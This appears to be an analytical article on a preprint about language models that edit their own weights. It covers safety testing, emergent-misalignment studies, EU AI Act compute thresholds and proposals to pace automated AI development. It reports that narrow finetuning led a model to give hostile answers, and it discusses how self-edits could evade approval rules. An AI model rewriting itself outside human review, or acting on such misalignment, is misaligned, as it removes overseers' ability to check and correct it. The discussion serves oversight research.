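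Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusals in the models they studied depended largely on one direction. A reviewer could therefore measure how much session 2's $u$ overlaps with such a direction. Fan and colleagues do not report this measurement, and it would cover only behaviours whose directions are already known.

Two studies from 2025 show that a narrow change to a model can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced a similar effect with a change that writes in only a single direction.

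The studies show that neither a narrow task nor a small change to the weights guarantees a small change in behaviour. They are not evidence that the Illinois edits are dangerous, because both studies used gradient training on harmful examples, while the 27B model worked only on maths. In a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, the effect largely disappeared when the training examples said that the insecure code was for a security class.

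Reviewers therefore have to test behaviour, and rare failures take a lot of testing. If a model gives $n$ independent answers without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a rate of harmful answers above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test answers. That is feasible, since the main maths evaluation used 3,920 answers per model. But a model that gives one harmful answer in 10,000 would pass a test of 3,000 about three times in four, and it would give about 100 harmful answers in a million. The test questions also have to resemble what people will ask.

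The paired test would work well for safety. The researchers could replace the maths problems with risky requests and count how many answers went from safe to unsafe and how many went the other way. This would separate the effect of the edit from faults the base model already had. Fan and colleagues would have needed only the new questions and a way to grade the answers. Their request concerns models that people are going to use, so skipping the test didn't break their own rule, but one worked example would have made the rule much clearer.

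### Who could require approval

A company can require approval for its own models because it controls the files and the computers. OpenAI describes such a system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and then to release, and has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. Extending this review to self-edited models would be a small step.

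Nobody has that control over a model that anyone can download. Fan and colleagues write in the earlier abstract that self-rewriting takes "only an open model and hours on one GPU", which makes their request unenforceable. Restricting the edited files wouldn't help much, because anyone who reads that session 8 added 0.5 to the time-step bias of every linear-attention layer can make the same model in minutes.

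Approval could still be required later. A website that hosts models could ask for test results before listing an edited one, and a hospital or bank could refuse to buy a product whose model rewrites itself without review. Neither would stop someone from editing a model privately.

The European Union's AI Act instead gives the provider of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of $10^{23}$ operations.

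A self-rewriting session is nowhere near that. A modern GPU performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, so three hours come to

$$10^{15} \times 10{,}800 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{19}$$

Even if all of this counted as training, reaching the lower threshold of $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ would take about 3,000 sessions. By this criterion, someone who runs a few sessions at home does not take on any of a provider's duties.

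That seems reasonable for a 6.6-point gain in maths, but computation is a poor measure of what an edit does. Overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise takes almost no computation, and it cut the 27B model's score to 0%. If models become good at rewriting themselves, a rule based on training compute will miss effective changes that need little computation. The Commission could still rely on its more general test of whether the model has changed significantly, but somebody would have to notice the change first.

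The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, come closer to the request. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't count as substantial. A provider could perhaps specify that a model may adjust one bias within a narrow range, but an edit that the model invents during a conversation would be much harder to specify in advance.

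### The wider debate about automated AI development

People inside the largest AI companies are also asking for much stronger controls. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Huxiu overview quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed.

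Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a law for the leading labs with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

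Under both these proposals and the Illinois request, people would examine an improved system before it improves anything else, but the cases they apply to are very different. Amodei's plan covers a few companies with huge computing resources, so it would not apply to a university group editing a 27B model. The waiting period also suits large training runs better than quick edits. In 60 days, one GPU could run 480 three-hour sessions, and perhaps no single edit would make the model "much stronger".

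David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to companies shaping their industry's rules for their own benefit, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. The concern is reasonable, since a company like Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. But a rule that benefits a large company can still be justified, so the objection doesn't settle whether the controls are needed.

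The Illinois request is much less open to this charge. It comes from university researchers, who ask for a test and a decision by a person. The requirement would become a burden if small developers had to pay for an outside evaluation of every edit. A government could avoid this by requiring approval only for models above a certain capability or for products in which mistakes are dangerous.

Outside testing also has limits. Salvaggio describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an independent evaluation group, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, but Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that the details might help competitors. An approver of self-made models could face the same problem, because a full account of a successful edit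 would also show others how to make it.

### How readers received the preprint

In a short commentary on 27 November, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, wrote that people might one day cite the preprint as "a major turning point". He also suggested that the abstract alone was probably enough to get the gist. People who read only the abstract will miss the request for approval and the fact that every session started again from the same weights. Downes also wrote that self-repair improves with size, which is too generous because only the largest model repaired anything.

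About a day after Jiajun Fan, the first author, submitted the paper to Hugging Face, it had six upvotes, including one from Fan's account. The only comments came from Fan and an automated account that recommends similar papers.

Goedecke, Willison and Maier criticized weight editing in the first days of November, before the preprint appeared, so their criticism concerns the MIT work. Some of it applies less to the Illinois experiment. For example, Willison reports Honnibal's complaint that the MIT researchers confused what a model can do by reading raw weights with what it can do using code, but Fan and colleagues make clear that their model used code and tests throughout.

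Maier objected that the MIT experiments varied in strength. Some covered thousands of trials, while others rested on three or four correct answers to toy problems. The preprint is similarly uneven, with a large main evaluation but only single sessions with the smaller models. Maier also praised the MIT team for releasing its complete logs. Anyone who had to approve a self-made model would want the same logs, including those from failed sessions.
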